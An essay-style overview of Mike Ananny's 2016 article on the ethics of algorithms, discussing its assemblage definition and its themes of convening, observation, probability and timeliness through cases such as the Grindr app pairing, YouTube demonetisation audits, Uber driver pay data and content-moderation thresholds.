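# Mike Ananny's "Toward an Ethics of Algorithms"

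## The article and its definition of an algorithm

"Toward an Ethics of Algorithms: Convening, Observation, Probability, and Timeliness" is a 2016 article by Mike Ananny in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values* (volume 41, issue 1, pages 93–117). It is about the ethics of software that sorts people and information, such as the software that ranks pages for a search engine or picks the posts a social network's members see first. Ananny argues that an ethics of algorithms should examine the whole arrangement of code, people, institutions and norms that gives the software its effects, because the software alone is usually the wrong thing to judge.

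Ananny is an associate professor of communication and journalism at the University of Southern California, where he studies how the technologies and cultures of media production shape public life. According to the USC Annenberg profile *Mike Ananny*, he studied human biology and computer science at Toronto, then studied at the MIT Media Lab and earned a doctorate in communication at Stanford. The account below is based on the article's abstract and other published work, some of it by Ananny, not on the article's full text.

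### The conference behind the article

In May 2013 New York University held a two-day conference called "Governing Algorithms". It drew people from more than a dozen fields, and they did not always understand one another. Moritz Hardt, a panelist and computer scientist then at IBM, recalls in *Occupy algorithms* (2013) that he spent about an hour trying to learn what "socio-technical performativity of algorithms" meant, and later could not remember. The conference title was ambiguous on purpose. Francesca Musiani, who attended, distinguishes in *Governance by algorithms* between how algorithms regulate people and how institutions might regulate algorithms. Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz's *Governing Algorithms* (2013), a discussion paper written for the event, questioned whether "the algorithm" was a coherent thing to study.

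Ananny spoke on the last of the four panels. As NYU Law reported, Daniel Neyland of Goldsmiths, University of London, described his work on the ethics of a video surveillance system, and Ananny and the computer scientist Karrie Karahalios responded.

A special issue of *Science, Technology, & Human Values* followed, with six pieces, including Ananny's. The site Governing Algorithms (2015) announced them online that October, ahead of the printed issue. In the introduction, Malte Ziewitz treated algorithms as a modern myth, both powerful and inscrutable, and asked what keeps that image going. Lucas Introna wrote about how plagiarism-detection software governs academic writing, and Neyland wrote up the surveillance project. Kate Crawford asked whether an algorithm can be "agonistic", that is, leave room for open political conflict. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky set out a way to examine automated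 decisions, such as credit scores, for efficiency and fairness.

These pieces belong to the early years of what scholars now call critical algorithm studies, research in the social sciences, humanities and law that treats algorithms as social and political objects. One of the field's founding texts is *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014) by Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar who gave the conference's first panel paper. It discusses the growing role of algorithms in selecting what people take to be relevant. Gillespie and the anthropologist Nick Seaver also kept a reading list for the field. By its last update in December 2016, the list had well over a hundred items, and they complained that many new contributions ignored work in neighbouring disciplines. They put Ananny's article under accountability and policy, but his definition would have fitted just as well under their heading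 for work that treats algorithms as "complex technical assemblages".

### From a set of steps to an assemblage

In computing, an algorithm is a defined series of steps that turns input into output. Kitchin (2014), in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, gives the example of counting Ireland's "ghost estates", housing developments left unfinished or empty after the property crash of 2008. Somebody first has to decide what counts as a ghost estate. Kitchin defines it as an estate of ten or more houses of which more than half are vacant or under construction. A programmer can then write code that applies this rule to a database and counts the matches. The algorithm is the procedure, which stays the same in any programming language. But people chose the thresholds of ten houses and one half, and other thresholds could have given a different count.

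In the abstract, Ananny defines "networked information algorithms" as "assemblages of institutionally situated code, practices, and norms". These assemblages can "create, sustain, and signify relationships among people and data" through "minimally observable, semiautonomous action".

An assemblage, in this sense, is an arrangement of people, machines, rules and institutions whose effects come from how the parts work together. Changing one part may change the effects even if the others stay the same. Ananny has kept to this view, and *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (Ananny, 2022) cites two pages of the 2016 article, among other works, for the claim that algorithmic systems consist of people, classifications, institutions and values as well as computer code.

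The abstract gives no example, but a social network's news feed makes the rest of its dense definition easier to follow. In the narrow computing sense, the feed's algorithm scores every post that a member could see and puts the posts in order.

"Institutionally situated" adds the company, which sells advertising, pays engineers to raise some measure of use, and answers to shareholders and regulators. If a public broadcaster ran the same scoring code, with a duty to inform and no advertisements to sell, its managers would supply different data and judge success by a different number, and members would end up with a different feed. More basically, the institution matters because ethical demands must be addressed to someone who has duties, here the company that chose the sorting procedure and profits from it rather than the procedure itself.

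The company and everyone around it bring code, practices and norms to the feed. Engineers test and adjust the weights in the scoring formula. Publishers rewrite headlines because they have noticed which ones do well, and members "like" a cousin's photographs out of politeness, which the system records as interest. Ideas about what makes a good post underlie all of this. Hardt reports that the chief concern of Gillespie's panel was that no objective notion of relevance exists, so a ranking that looks neutral contains hundreds of design choices made by people the user never meets. Someone who read only the code would learn how much weight a click carries, but would still have to ask the engineers why a click should count as approval.

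The phrase about relationships describes what the feed has power over. The feed creates a relationship when it shows a user a stranger's comment under a friend's post and the user and the stranger start to argue. It sustains one when an acquaintance with an old classmate survives only because the classmate's news keeps appearing year after year. To signify a relationship, the least obvious of the three verbs, is to give it a meaning. Gillespie and Seaver's list includes a 2015 study of Facebook users by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, whose title quotes one user's explanation for a friend's missing posts, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]". The feed had left the posts out, and the user took their absence as a fact about the friendship.

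That user's mistake also shows what "minimally observable" means. Users see the finished list but not the posts that were left out. "Semiautonomous" means that no editor picks each item, although people choose the goal, supply the data and step in when they want to. Even the engineers may be unable to explain what such a system produces. Paul Dourish's *Algorithms and their others* (2016) retells a case involving Twitter's list of trending topics, which is similar to the news feed. Occupy Wall Street protesters were surprised that their movement never trended, and some suspected censorship. Twitter's engineers denied it but could not explain the result. They knew which factors the system weighed, but they would also have needed to know how millions of people were picking up and repeating topics at that moment, and the list itself was influencing what those people searched for and reposted.

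This last part of the definition complicates ordinary moral judgment. People usually look for a person who caused the harm and either intended it or could have foreseen it. But a feed can cut someone off from their friends without anyone deciding that it should, and without that person finding out.

### What kind of ethics

The abstract starts from the journalism scholar John C. Merrill's modest definition of ethics as the study of "what we ought to do". When this is combined with a broad idea of an algorithm, the "we" can include the engineers, the managers who set their targets, the advertisers, the regulators and the members.

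Ananny's stated aim is to sketch "an empirically grounded, pragmatic ethics". Empirically grounded means that the inquiry begins with systems in operation and what they do to people. Pragmatic means, roughly, that one judges a way of describing a system by what it helps people notice and change. Ananny applies the same approach to a different problem in the 2022 essay, declining to settle exactly what an algorithmic error is and asking what is at stake when one person sees an error and another sees a system working as intended. For a news feed, a pragmatic inquirer would ask which people the feed brings together, what it suggests they do and how long it gives them to respond, and would spend little time on whether ranking by popularity is right in general. These questions are close to the abstract's account, which locates an algorithm's ethics in its power to convene people, to suggest actions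 based on similarity and probability, and to control timing.

Neyland's project gives a reason to work this way. The European Union had granted €2.8 million for an "ethical" surveillance system, to be tried at an airport and a railway station. The system would show operators less footage and automatically delete most of what the cameras recorded. Neyland's job was to assess its ethics. *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* explains why he set aside the two traditional methods, judging the system by its consequences or judging it against a list of principles. Both seemed to need a finished object with a settled future, which he did not have.

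The rule for abandoned luggage shows the difficulty. The system sends an operator a text alert if a person and a bag separate, the bag stops moving, and the two remain a certain distance apart for a certain time. The distance might be two metres or ten, and the time ten seconds or sixty. The operator can open a clip of a few seconds and decide whether the alert deserves attention. To judge whether the rule was ethical, Neyland could not point to one clear consequence or to a principle that it plainly kept or broke, because so much depended on the distance and time chosen, the building and the operator. He chose to follow the project closely as it developed and to report to an ethics board.

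The drawback of this approach was apparent at the conference, where Hardt noted that Neyland, the project's in-house ethicist, had found it hard to give practical advice on how to build the system. An engineer who must soon choose between two metres and ten gets limited help from a study of how the choice came about. Ananny's approach is open to the same complaint because it also starts from systems in use.

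### Has the word become too big?

Ananny uses "algorithm" to mean something much larger than what computer scientists mean by it. Dourish, a computer scientist who gave one of the conference's closing talks, objects to this habit in the field at large. He begins with the programming pioneer Niklaus Wirth's formula that algorithms plus data structures make programs, then lists what an algorithm is not. Most programs also read files, check for errors and keep logs, none of which is part of an algorithm in the professional sense. The procedure that prevents congestion on the internet governs two computers at once, often running different organisations' software, so it can't be located in one place. Faster machines can make a weapons simulation useful for new kinds of design without any change to its algorithm. Dourish cites Ananny's article as part of this argument, writing that the "governing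 dynamics" of algorithms are "as much platform effects".

Dourish's worry is partly practical. Engineers use the word "algorithm" fairly precisely, and he thinks critics who invent their own meaning are unlikely to persuade the people who could change anything. Suppose a critic tells the feed's engineers that "the algorithm" isolates people. The fault could lie in the scoring formula, the record of past clicks, the advertising targets or the screen layout, and each would need a different repair.

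Ananny has a good answer to most of this. He leaves the engineers' word "algorithm" as it is and defines a longer term, "networked information algorithm". In the 2022 essay he again accepts the computing sense before saying that he means more. Dourish's examples also support Ananny, because if one algorithm has different effects on different machines and with different data, then anyone who wants to judge the effects must look at the machines and the data too. In *Algorithm*, a draft essay on the site Culture Digitally, Gillespie makes the related point that people who talk about algorithms are troubled by the insertion of procedure into social life, and seldom by the mathematical object.

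The definition still gives an investigator no rule for where the feed's assemblage stops. It could stop at the company, or it could include the advertisers or the makers of the phones. Ananny comes close to admitting this in 2022, when he writes that attempts to sort algorithmic failures into neat causes usually expose the critic's own political investments. Dourish's vocabulary is better for saying which part is broken. An investigator can use it within Ananny's wider frame, and a critic who wants engineers to listen probably should.

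### Can an algorithm be wrong on its own?

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) raise the other objection in *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*. They list Ananny among those who have cautioned against reading code, and they think such caution is a mistake because many algorithms are in textbooks, where any programmer can read them. Their article began as a response to Neyland at the conference. Their co-author Karahalios was Ananny's fellow panellist, and they thank Ananny in a note.

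Their opening case is a Hewlett-Packard webcam that, in a widely watched 2009 video, followed a white woman's face but did not follow a Black man's. The company could choose from several published methods of finding faces. One uses the pattern of light and dark patches around the eyes and nose, and because it depends on contrast, it detects dark-skinned faces less easily. Others use a fixed set of skin colours, or the edge between a body and its background. Choosing a method means choosing what counts as a face, and people can examine that choice before anyone uses the camera.

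Sandvig and colleagues then imagine a station surveillance system that picks people out by skin colour, using a rule from a real 1996 paper. The rule accepts pixels with a hue between 110 and 150 and a saturation between 20 and 60, along with a second, overlapping band. They concede that the rule cannot be racist by itself if it is judged by its consequences, because these depend on where and how somebody uses it, and even the difference in natural light between Finland and Singapore could change them. But the rule can be racist if it is judged by duty, because a procedure that sorts by skin colour breaks a ban on considering race whatever the outcome. They do not hold that strict view themselves, but they believe that some rules of this type could exist for algorithms. One precedent is a ban that stopped travel-booking systems from ranking more profitable itineraries above shorter, cheaper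 ones.

The best reply is that the prohibition comes from outside the algorithm. The same band of hues would be unobjectionable in software that helps a dermatologist outline a mole. It is suspect in a station because of civil rights law and a public argument about policing, which are the institutions and norms that Ananny's definition includes. Sandvig and colleagues' second scenario also supports this reply. In that scenario, the system contains no rule about race, but it learns from past data and may come to single out people of one race because the operators who supplied the data did so. Reading the published procedure would not reveal this. R. Stuart Geiger, who studied the automated programs that help to run Wikipedia, reaches a similar conclusion in *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017). He argues that secret source code is a real barrier to accountability but "far from the only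 one", since a program such as AnomieBot exists to support a particular organisational process, with its own norms and principles.

Still, the objection is partly right. Code is one of the parts Ananny names, so his definition gives no reason to leave it unread, and if he did warn people off reading it, the warning was too broad. An analyst can also read code before the system has hurt anyone, an advantage that studying the whole assemblage lacks. How much the analyst learns depends on the system. An outsider would learn nearly everything about who gets left out from a line of code that pushed every link to a competitor down the page, but very little from the training procedure of a news feed that learned its ranking from members' clicks.

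## How algorithms form groups and what can be observed

Ananny counts convening people, which means bringing them together as a group, among the powers of an algorithmic assemblage. The assemblage can do this without calling a meeting because it sorts people using data about them.

*Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025), a framework for describing software that determines who sees what, separates the signals people send on purpose, such as likes and ratings, from those they produce incidentally, such as clicks and watch time. Suppose a job site collects both. Its software finds members whose records look alike, say people who browse after ten at night and skip anything more than an hour's travel away. It filters out some vacancies for them and puts others lower on the page. As a result, a few thousand people see fewer management jobs than other members with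 the same qualifications. They share a situation that could affect their earnings, but none of them is likely to notice, since each sees only one list.

Being sorted by an algorithm is different from joining a group by choice, such as a chess club, whose members know that it exists, can find one another and can leave. A census category is a closer comparison, because officials draw up the categories and nobody asks to be put in one. But the census office publishes its categories, so a campaigner can look up how many widowed tenants there are and argue on their behalf. The job site's group has no name and may not exist as a list anywhere, and its membership may change when the records do. The sorting also affects people immediately, by changing what they see, whereas a census count affects them later, through decisions about schools or housing.

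### Do the people in such a group have a claim?

The philosopher John Dewey's idea of a public gives one reason to treat convening as an ethical matter. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) adopts his view that a public consists of strangers brought together by an issue, rather than a fixed social group. For example, a factory's waste might bring together everyone living downstream.

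This leads to an argument, reconstructed here in words that are not Ananny's. People who share the consequences of an arrangement should be able to deliberate about it together, but they can't if they don't know that a system has sorted them. Whoever sorted them therefore owes them something.

The opening premise is too broad. Ten thousand people who see the same umbrella advertisement share a consequence but have nothing to discuss. The premise is more plausible for serious consequences that someone could change, such as access to jobs. Even then, deliberation may be the wrong remedy. If the job site hid management jobs from women, a court could order it to stop, and the women should not have to debate the matter first.

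People affected by a system may also want different things from it. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The officials who use it might care most about its overall accuracy, while defendants might care more about how often it wrongly marks someone as a likely reoffender. The paper still favours deliberation because each side can learn the other's reasons, but it accepts that the two may never agree. The premise is therefore still defensible, but in a weaker form than "shared deliberation" suggests.

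Almost by definition, people cannot deliberate about a sorting they know nothing of. They can talk about job sites in general, and a union or a regulator can act for them, but neither gets far if nobody outside the company knows whom the sorting affected. The members of a sorted group also need to be able to find each other. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) compares two groups of users who each suspected a rating system. On Booking.com, people noticed that hotel scores did not match their expectations, but the site gave them few ways to talk to one another and they mostly acted alone. Small-business owners on Yelp suspected that its review filter was biased against businesses that did not advertise there. They compared notes and planned in the site's forums, and lawsuits followed.

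Having a problem in common doesn't by itself entitle people to an explanation, since nobody owes one to strangers hit by the same storm. But a company chose to sort people, profits from sorting them and is often the only party able to tell anyone about it. This seems enough to establish a duty, but it leaves open what the duty is. Introducing the members to one another could harm them. For example, a lender that wrote to its riskiest borrowers with all of their addresses showing would expose every one of them. It would be more sensible to ask companies to tell each person privately how the system has treated them, and to let someone who represents them see the pooled figures.

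### Publics that a company calculates

Sometimes a company does tell people that they belong to a group. Gillespie uses the term "calculated public" for a group that an algorithm produces and presents, such as "customers like you". An MIT Comparative Media Studies announcement of one of his talks describes calculated publics as snapshots of the "public" around us. In *The Relevance of Algorithms*, Gillespie asks how such a picture changes a public's sense of itself and who is best placed to benefit from it. Data & Society's *When Algorithms Become Culture* places today's lists of trending topics in a long history that includes opinion polls, audience ratings and market research.

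Crawford (2016), in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, applies the idea to Amazon. A woman is buying books by people she will hear at the Governing Algorithms conference. When she orders Lisa Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, Amazon shows her that customers who bought it also bought a history of spam, a book on the brain sciences and an ethnography of programmers. She wonders who these customers are and what they have in common. She then looks up Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, and Amazon offers her books by Eric Schmidt and Kevin Kelly, both of whom Morozov has publicly criticised. Some buyers may have wanted to read both sides, but Amazon's page shows only that the books sell together, not whether anyone loved or hated them.

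Crawford doubts that even senior developers at Amazon could say exactly how this group of customers came about. Publishers have also interfered with Amazon's popularity ranking. Free copies once counted as sales, so a publisher could raise a book's position with a large giveaway. Amazon later cut the value of a free copy to roughly a tenth of that of a paid one. Publishers had long used similar tricks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Crawford concludes that the book-buying public was a calculated one before Amazon existed.

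The woman is better off than the job site's members in one respect, because she knows that Amazon has grouped her with other customers. But she cannot contact them or ask why they bought what they did. By the argument above, Amazon owes her little, because not much depends on a book suggestion. If a lender set her interest rate by what "customers like you" had done, she would have a much stronger claim to know which customers it considered similar to her.

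### Winners without an argument

Crawford argues more broadly that designers build ranking and recommendation algorithms to produce clear "winners" from contests over information, while the contest itself stays hidden. She relies on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy needs open struggle between adversaries and that every consensus leaves someone out.

Crawford's most troubling case comes from Reddit, a discussion site where users' votes decide which posts rise. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, users tried to identify the bombers from photographs. Hundreds voted for the theory that one suspect was a missing student. Within an hour, news organisations were naming the student, who had nothing to do with the attack. Crawford read what was left of the discussion and found people objecting, some angrily, to what one called a witch hunt, though anyone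 who looked only at the top of the page would have thought that users agreed on the theory.

She suggests that sites such as YouTube and Facebook follow the example of Wikipedia, where anyone can read an article's earlier versions and the editors' arguments about it. Users could then see who had objected to a deleted video and why.

Ananny's concern with convening begins earlier, before people know they have been grouped. Reddit's users had chosen to take part, and they knew what group they were in and what it was trying to do. The voting system hid a dispute among them. The people affected by the job site have not learned that they have anything to argue about, so there is no dispute to hide, and a discussion page would sit empty. Crawford's worry becomes relevant once they find out. They will probably disagree about what is happening to them, and if they meet on a site like Reddit, newcomers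 will see the most popular theory first.

### Seeing in two directions

Observation is one of the four concepts named in the title of Ananny's article, but it is not one of the three powers that the abstract traces. It appears instead in the definition, in the phrase "minimally observable", and is probably best understood as a condition that affects the other three. Convening, for instance, would be much less of a problem if people could see it.

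People can be observed through a system and can also observe it, but rarely to the same extent. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) documents both kinds of observation for Uber drivers in the UK. Uber's records cover the time drivers spend waiting for a job, driving to a passenger and carrying one. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that all of this is working time, but Uber still pays nothing for the waiting. Between 2020 and 2024 the drivers' average pay, before costs such as fuel, was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition of work and £15.98 by the tribunal's. Both figures come from the same records, which include the waiting time that Uber's definition leaves out.

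Drivers could see far less. In early 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's fee vary separately from trip to trip. Fares disappeared from drivers' weekly reports, and Uber forbade drivers to ask passengers what they had paid. At a workshop with the researchers, one driver described wondering during a quiet spell whether the system was ignoring drivers who had just turned down two jobs. Because of this suspicion, which may have been wrong, the driver decided to accept the next job "whether it suits me or not".

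Researchers who study social media face a similar obstacle. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a TikTok study named after the European Union's Digital Services Act, describes the usual workaround, called an algorithmic audit. In such an audit, researchers plan profiles that imitate a certain kind of user, carry out a fixed series of actions and infer from the recommendations how the system works.

### When users find the sorting themselves

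Ordinary users sometimes do this work without any researcher, which Shen, DeVos and colleagues call everyday algorithm auditing. Somebody notices something odd, others hear of it, and together they propose and test explanations. In the best case, the company then fixes the fault. Users can find problems that professionals miss. One company's team spent months looking for racial and gender bias in its image-captioning software, but learned only after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

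The paper likens users who audit as a group to a counterpublic, the philosopher Nancy Fraser's term for a separate arena in which disadvantaged people work out their own views. One of its examples is a 2019 campaign by YouTube creators who suspected that the company's software was "demonetising" videos on LGBTQ+ subjects by removing the advertisements that earned their makers money.

The creators tested 15,296 words one at a time and noted which ones made a video lose its advertising. They also made up longer titles and changed a single word in them. Tubefilter (2019) reported that when they replaced "gay" with "happy", or "lesbian" with "friend", every demonetised video got its advertising back. Because only that word had changed, this is good evidence that it had triggered the demonetisation. *Give everybody a little bit more equity*, a study of how creators respond to demonetisation, describes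 several of them coordinating and building tools to find the triggers systematically. This gave people who had each lost income separately a shared body of evidence.

The word list is harder to interpret. Titles with "abortion" always lost advertising, while those with "abortions" never did. "Colorado" lost it, some anti-gay slurs kept it, and "lesbian", "bisexual" and "queer" usually kept it but gave mixed results. This pattern looks more like the rough associations of software trained on past decisions than a list somebody wrote. That fits YouTube's denial, reported by The Independent, that it kept a list of queer vocabulary. It doesn't clear the company, since creators lose the same money either way. The creators who ran the tests warned against treating their results as a list of banned words, according to Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* (2019).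 Tests with invented titles also can't show how many real videos lost advertising, and outsiders couldn't tell how often YouTube retrained the software. Another group of creators sued YouTube over its treatment of LGBTQ+ videos. YouTube replied that the same policies applied to all content, KQED reported.

Shen, DeVos and colleagues offer limited guidance on this case. They blame YouTube's recommendation algorithm, although the creators had tested whether videos could carry advertising. YouTube is one of 15 cases in their list but not one of the four they examined closely. They found cases partly by searching the news and social media, which is likely to miss audits that led to nothing.

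More recent work still supports involving users in audits, but raises some doubts. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project to design auditing tools with teachers in Hawai'i, agrees that users can find problems that experts overlook, but notes that practitioners still tend to recruit them through crowdworking sites, which may not produce the best results. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) warns that participants often disagree and can reason from folk theories, which are their own informal explanations of how a system works.

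A folk theory can be wrong even when a lot of data seems to support it. Many creators believe that TikTok "shadow bans" political videos, showing them to fewer people without notice. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, followed 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics, recording views every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, one side seemed to reach fewer people, with a p-value below 10<sup>−140</sup>, meaning that chance would almost never produce such a gap if the readings were independent. But successive readings of one video are nearly identical, and when they compared whole accounts, no significant gap remained. They then assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist, and the hourly method still reported a significant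 gap 95 per cent of the time.

A few dozen accounts are too few to rule out milder suppression, and view counts reflect both TikTok's choices and the audience's, with no way to separate the two. Still, users who compare their view counts on a forum are doing a rougher version of the hourly analysis, and they may form a public around sorting that never happened.

The Uber drivers had better evidence because it came from the company. Data protection law lets people in the UK demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, made this demand for drivers, and 258 of them pooled records of more than 1.5 million trips. Each driver's data typically arrived in 40 to 45 files with no trip ID numbers, so Binns and colleagues had to match payments to journeys by their times. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure. *FairFare* (2025) presents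 a similar tool that labour organisers can use to collect drivers' past ride and pay data.

The pooled records confirmed part of what Uber had said. Its average cut of the fare was still 25 per cent after dynamic pricing. But the median had risen to 29 per cent, the cut on some trips was over half, and Uber took its largest shares from the most expensive journeys. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, so even these drivers did not all have the same interest. The drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000 and may have had more grievances than most. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing, so Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. But the uneven cuts follow directly from the new pricing. Around the end of 2024 Uber began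 to show drivers its average cut for each week, but drivers cannot use that average to work out which trips cost them most.

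## Acting on probabilities and controlling time

Ananny's abstract lists the power to suggest actions based on similarity and probability among the powers of algorithms. A score for how alike two records are starts to matter when a company uses it to recommend an app, hide a post or raise an alarm.

A measure of similarity can easily become a suggestion. An app store records each app's category, its description and the phones that carry it. Software compares these records and gives each pair of apps a score, such as the share of one app's users who also have the other. The store then shows the highest-scoring apps under a heading such as "related". That heading implies a good reason to put the two apps together, although the score only describes the records.

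Even the score for how related two apps are depends on a choice of method, because there is no true degree of relatedness to find. Suppose half of all phone owners have a torch app, and 60 per cent of people with a dating app have it too. The overlap is large mostly because the torch app is popular. A store that counts raw overlap will recommend the torch app to nearly everyone, while one that corrects for popularity will recommend rarer apps, which can score highly because of a few coincidences.

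### The Grindr listing

On 13 April 2011 Ananny, then a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, was installing Grindr, an app that gay and bisexual men use to meet each other, on an Android phone. At the top of the store's list of "related" and "relevant" apps was "Sex Offender Search", a free app for finding registered sex offenders nearby, which its makers offered to parents as a way to protect their children. Ananny wrote a column about this for *The Atlantic*. Boing Boing quoted it in *Why does Android marketplace link apps for gay men and apps for sex offenders?* (2011), and Xtra Magazine published a version as *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders*.

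Ananny could not find out why the store had paired the two apps, because companies such as Google did not publish their methods. The column considers four explanations. Many people might have installed both apps, which Ananny thought unlikely given their different audiences. A human curator might have linked them. The store might have treated their categories, "Social" and "Lifestyle", as close, but those categories held many other apps. Or the software might have matched words in the apps' descriptions, but the only word they shared was "sex", which also appeared in the description of an app about marine biology. Ananny may have dismissed the first explanation too quickly. If few people had installed Sex Offender Search, a handful of phones with both apps could have been enough to link them.

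The column describes two people whom the pairing might hurt. One is a man who has told nobody that he is attracted to men and hopes Grindr will be a low-risk first step. When he sees the list, he fears that someone is tracking him and gives up, or he starts to wonder whether the link is true. The other is looking at Sex Offender Search, sees Grindr beside it and takes this as proof that gay men are dangerous to children, a belief that repeated studies have contradicted. Ananny imagined both people and had no evidence of how real customers reacted. But the harm is plausible, because people may take a store's list for a neutral record of how the world is.

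The link could do this without anyone intending it. The pairing gets its meaning from an old slur, which doesn't appear in a table of keywords or downloads. An engineer who tested the software on maps and games would have seen sensible results. Lack of intent reduces the blame, but the harm to the man is the same, and still only the store can remove the listing.

One could object that adults can ignore silly suggestions, and that such suggestions are unavoidable because a store with 100,000 apps has about five billion possible pairs, too many to check in advance. Ananny answers that some people can laugh at a bad link and argue about it with their friends, but that this takes technical knowledge and confidence, which the man in the example may lack. The objection does limit what one can ask of the store, but the store could reasonably keep apps about crime out of its automatic suggestions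 and fix a bad pairing quickly once someone reports it.

### Errors that a company expects

Ananny developed the argument about probability in *Probably Speech, Maybe Free*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in August 2019. In the column, he had asked why a system linked two things; in the essay, he asks how sure a company must be before it acts and who lives with the mistakes. He argues that probability is a largely hidden logic by which social media companies govern speech, and that they use it both as a technique and as an excuse.

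One of the essay's cases is Amazon's face recognition tool, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of the US Congress through it, and the tool wrongly matched 28 of them with people whom police had arrested. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold, since 80 per cent was fine for pictures of hot dogs but Amazon advised police to use at least 95 per cent. The ACLU pointed out that 80 per cent was the default and that no contract obliged the police to change it. In Ananny's reading, Amazon left both the choice of threshold and the responsibility for errors to its customers.

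The word "confidence" adds to the confusion, because an 80 per cent similarity score does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance that two faces belong to the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the police search, since a large enough collection will contain strangers who look alike.

Percentages also hide who bears the errors, because they describe the whole collection of items. The essay quotes Monika Bickert of Facebook, who acknowledged that a company reviewing 100,000 items a day with 99 per cent accuracy may make a thousand errors. Those errors affect particular people, who have their posts removed or receive abuse that a filter missed. Ananny asked "who lives with the 10 percent error?" when Google reported that its trusted volunteers flagged videos correctly over 90 per cent of the time.

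The essay is less reliable when it generalises. Ananny writes that a "ban" makes little sense online because companies only make speech more or less likely to circulate. That is true of a video that people keep re-uploading, but someone who has lost an account would reasonably call it a ban. Ananny also misreads one figure. Facebook had said that once a story was rated false, it cut the story's future views by more than 80 per cent, but Ananny later restates this as fact-checking catching 80 per cent of falsehoods. A company could achieve that cut in views even if its fact-checkers never looked at most false stories. The error supports Ananny's wider point that a percentage means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of.

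### Where to set the threshold

In a hypothetical example, members of a social network publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. A filter scores each post by how likely it is to break the rule, and the company removes every post that scores above a threshold. At a lower threshold, the filter catches 95 per cent of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. At a higher threshold, it catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent.

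| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 500 | 2,000 |
| Innocent posts removed | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Share of removed posts that broke the rule | 32% | 62% |

At the looser setting, the filter flags only one innocent post in fifty, but innocent posts outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so about two-thirds of the removed posts are innocent.

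Overall accuracy doesn't help a company choose between the settings. The looser setting is right for 98.0 per cent of posts and the stricter one for 99.3 per cent, but removing nothing would be right for 99 per cent, more than the looser setting.

Moving from the stricter to the looser setting removes 1,500 more rule-breaking posts and 14,850 more innocent ones, or 9.9 innocent posts for each additional rule-breaking one. The looser setting is better only if leaving up a rule-breaking post is at least 9.9 times as bad as removing an innocent one. That ratio seems far too high for advertisements for fake watches, but it may be too low for threats that reveal someone's home address. Statisticians can calculate the ratio, but they cannot tell the company how bad a threat is compared with a lost post. Someone has to make that judgment, and a company makes it even by leaving the default in place.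 In legal scholarship, *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) also takes up this kind of weighing and pairs probability with proportionality.

The ratio still counts all innocent posts alike. If most of the 19,800 came from people writing in one dialect, those people would have grounds for complaint that the total does not show. Ananny suggests that groups under attack perhaps should not have to endure any of a company's errors, but no threshold can achieve this with an imperfect filter. If a company demands more certainty before removing anything, it will wrongly remove fewer of the group's own posts but leave up more of the abuse aimed at the group. Ananny's more practical proposal is to hold companies accountable for their error rates and thresholds as well as for individual errors.

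Human judgment also errs, as the essay concedes in discussing suicide risk. If moderators reading the same million posts would wrongly remove 30,000 of them, even the looser filter is an improvement. This is a good argument for using a filter, but it doesn't settle where people should set the threshold. Tired moderators make scattered mistakes that a colleague may catch, whereas a filter that misreads a dialect may do so for everyone who writes in it. But a company can measure a filter's errors before using it and correct them everywhere at once, which is much harder to do with the habits of thousands of moderators.

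### Three kinds of control over time

Timeliness, the last concept in the article's title, is about a system's power to set at least three things: when and in what order information appears, when a prediction triggers action, and how long people have to respond or correct an error.

The trending list on Weibo, a large Chinese social network, is a clear case of power over order. It ranks 50 topics and changes every minute. Sun, Liu and Waxman (2024), in *A dynamical measure of algorithmically infused visibility*, recorded it from December 2022 to March 2023 and collected about 5.7 million entries on 27,012 topics, so an average topic spent about three and a half hours on the list. They measure a topic's visibility as

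V(D) = Σ 1/R<sub>i</sub><sup>D</sup>

where R<sub>i</sub> is the topic's rank in each minute that it appears, and D sets how much a high rank counts. If D is 0, the formula simply counts minutes. If D is 1, a minute in first place counts as much as twenty minutes in twentieth place. A topic that holds first place for 10 minutes then scores 10, while one that stays twentieth for 100 minutes scores only 5.

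The measure accounts for much of the variation in how often people read a topic. It can't show how much of that readership was caused by the rank, because Weibo's "hotness" index already takes readership into account, along with how recent and important a topic is. Weibo does not explain exactly how it calculates the index.

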